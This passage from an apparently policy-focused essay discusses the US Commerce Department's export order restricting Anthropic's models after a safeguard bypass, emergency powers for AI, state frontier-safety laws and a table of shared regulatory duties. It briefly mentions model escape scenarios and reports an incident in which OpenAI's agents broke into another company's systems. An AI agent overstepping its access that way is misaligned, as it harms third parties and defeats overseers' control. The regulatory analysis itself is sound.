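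The order ended in stages. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations on 26 June, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

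According to DW, besides training its new classifier, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to bring the restrictions back. In September he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### An export rule used as a safety rule

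Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited covers users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The essay also gives reason to doubt that answering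 a question exports anything, since the user receives a reply but not the model's weights.

The government could respond that a rival can collect huge numbers of replies and use them to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover a finished program just because someone could, with great effort, work out its source code. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

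Even if the order was lawful, a user's nationality was a poor guide to the danger. As written, the order would have left the bypass available to any American criminal while stopping a Danish hospital from using Fable 5 to find flaws in its own network. It worked as a safety measure only because Anthropic had to block access for everyone. A better classifier was the remedy that mattered, and export law has no test for whether a classifier is good enough. The order also could not restrict substitutes such as Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

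The order also interfered with the administration's own programme for selling American AI to allies. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that abruptly cutting off foreign access to models showed that government decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme.

In the officials' defence, the bypass was closed within three weeks, they had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and they had few other powers. Export controls also make sense against a different danger, the transfer of model weights abroad. But even if the order was justified, as Bullock argues, the government had to improvise with powers designed for something else and gave the company no due process.

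An emergency power written for AI could require notice, evidence and a quick appeal. These requirements would be equally useful for a bypass of a model's hacking safeguards, a pathogen or a runaway agent, but the grounds for using the power would have to differ. Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The scale makes sense for misuse, but it doesn't apply to a model that escapes on its own, since that doesn't involve a user bypassing safeguards.

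### Paperwork and patchworks

A duty vague enough to fit every risk may require very little for any of them. xAI's framework is one example, and the computer industry's trade association warned that the Illinois audits could become "process for process's sake". The draft Great American AI Act offered a partial remedy by letting the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks. A useful minimum would have to specify what counts as a good biological test or adequate monitoring of an agent, so regulators who take a common duty seriously have to vary its requirements by risk.

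Separate laws each have their own paperwork, but the burden on frontier developers is smaller than people might infer from the 1,200 or more AI bills that states considered in 2025. Few of those bills became law, and most AI bills concern other subjects. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts only a handful each session on catastrophic harm. The three frontier laws are nearly identical, so a developer can write one framework for all of them. Illinois can also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own.

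A small company that sells hiring software in 30 states has a stronger complaint, because it may face different notices, definitions and deadlines for the same product. States can solve this by agreeing on common wording for each subject, without covering hiring and biological weapons in one statute.

### Which duties to share

The table divides each duty into a part that can be the same for every severe risk and a part that can't.

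| Duty | Shared part | Separate part |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | One office, one form and one deadline for a first notice | The details and deadline for the full account |
| Whistleblower protection | Nearly everything | Secure channels for sensitive biological or security information |
| Safety frameworks | One public document with a minimum level of detail | Danger thresholds, tests and safeguards |
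| Audits | Licensing, independence, access and checks on whether the company kept its promises | Specialist judgements and a verdict for each risk |
| Emergency orders | Notice, evidence and appeal | Grounds for acting and conditions for lifting the order |
| Precautions | Security for the model's weights | Most of the rest, including DNA screening and limits on agents |

These shared duties suit frontier developers. A hospital that uses a chatbot needs a way to report harm the chatbot causes to patients, but the hospital has no model weights to guard and no reason to write a framework on biological weapons.

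The first incident notice should be short and shouldn't require the company to classify the incident. OpenAI needed a day to connect its own alarm to Hugging Face and five more weeks to publish a full account of what its agents had done. It could have told a regulator within 72 hours that a model had broken into another company's systems, then decided whether this was hacking, an accident or loss of control after reading the logs.
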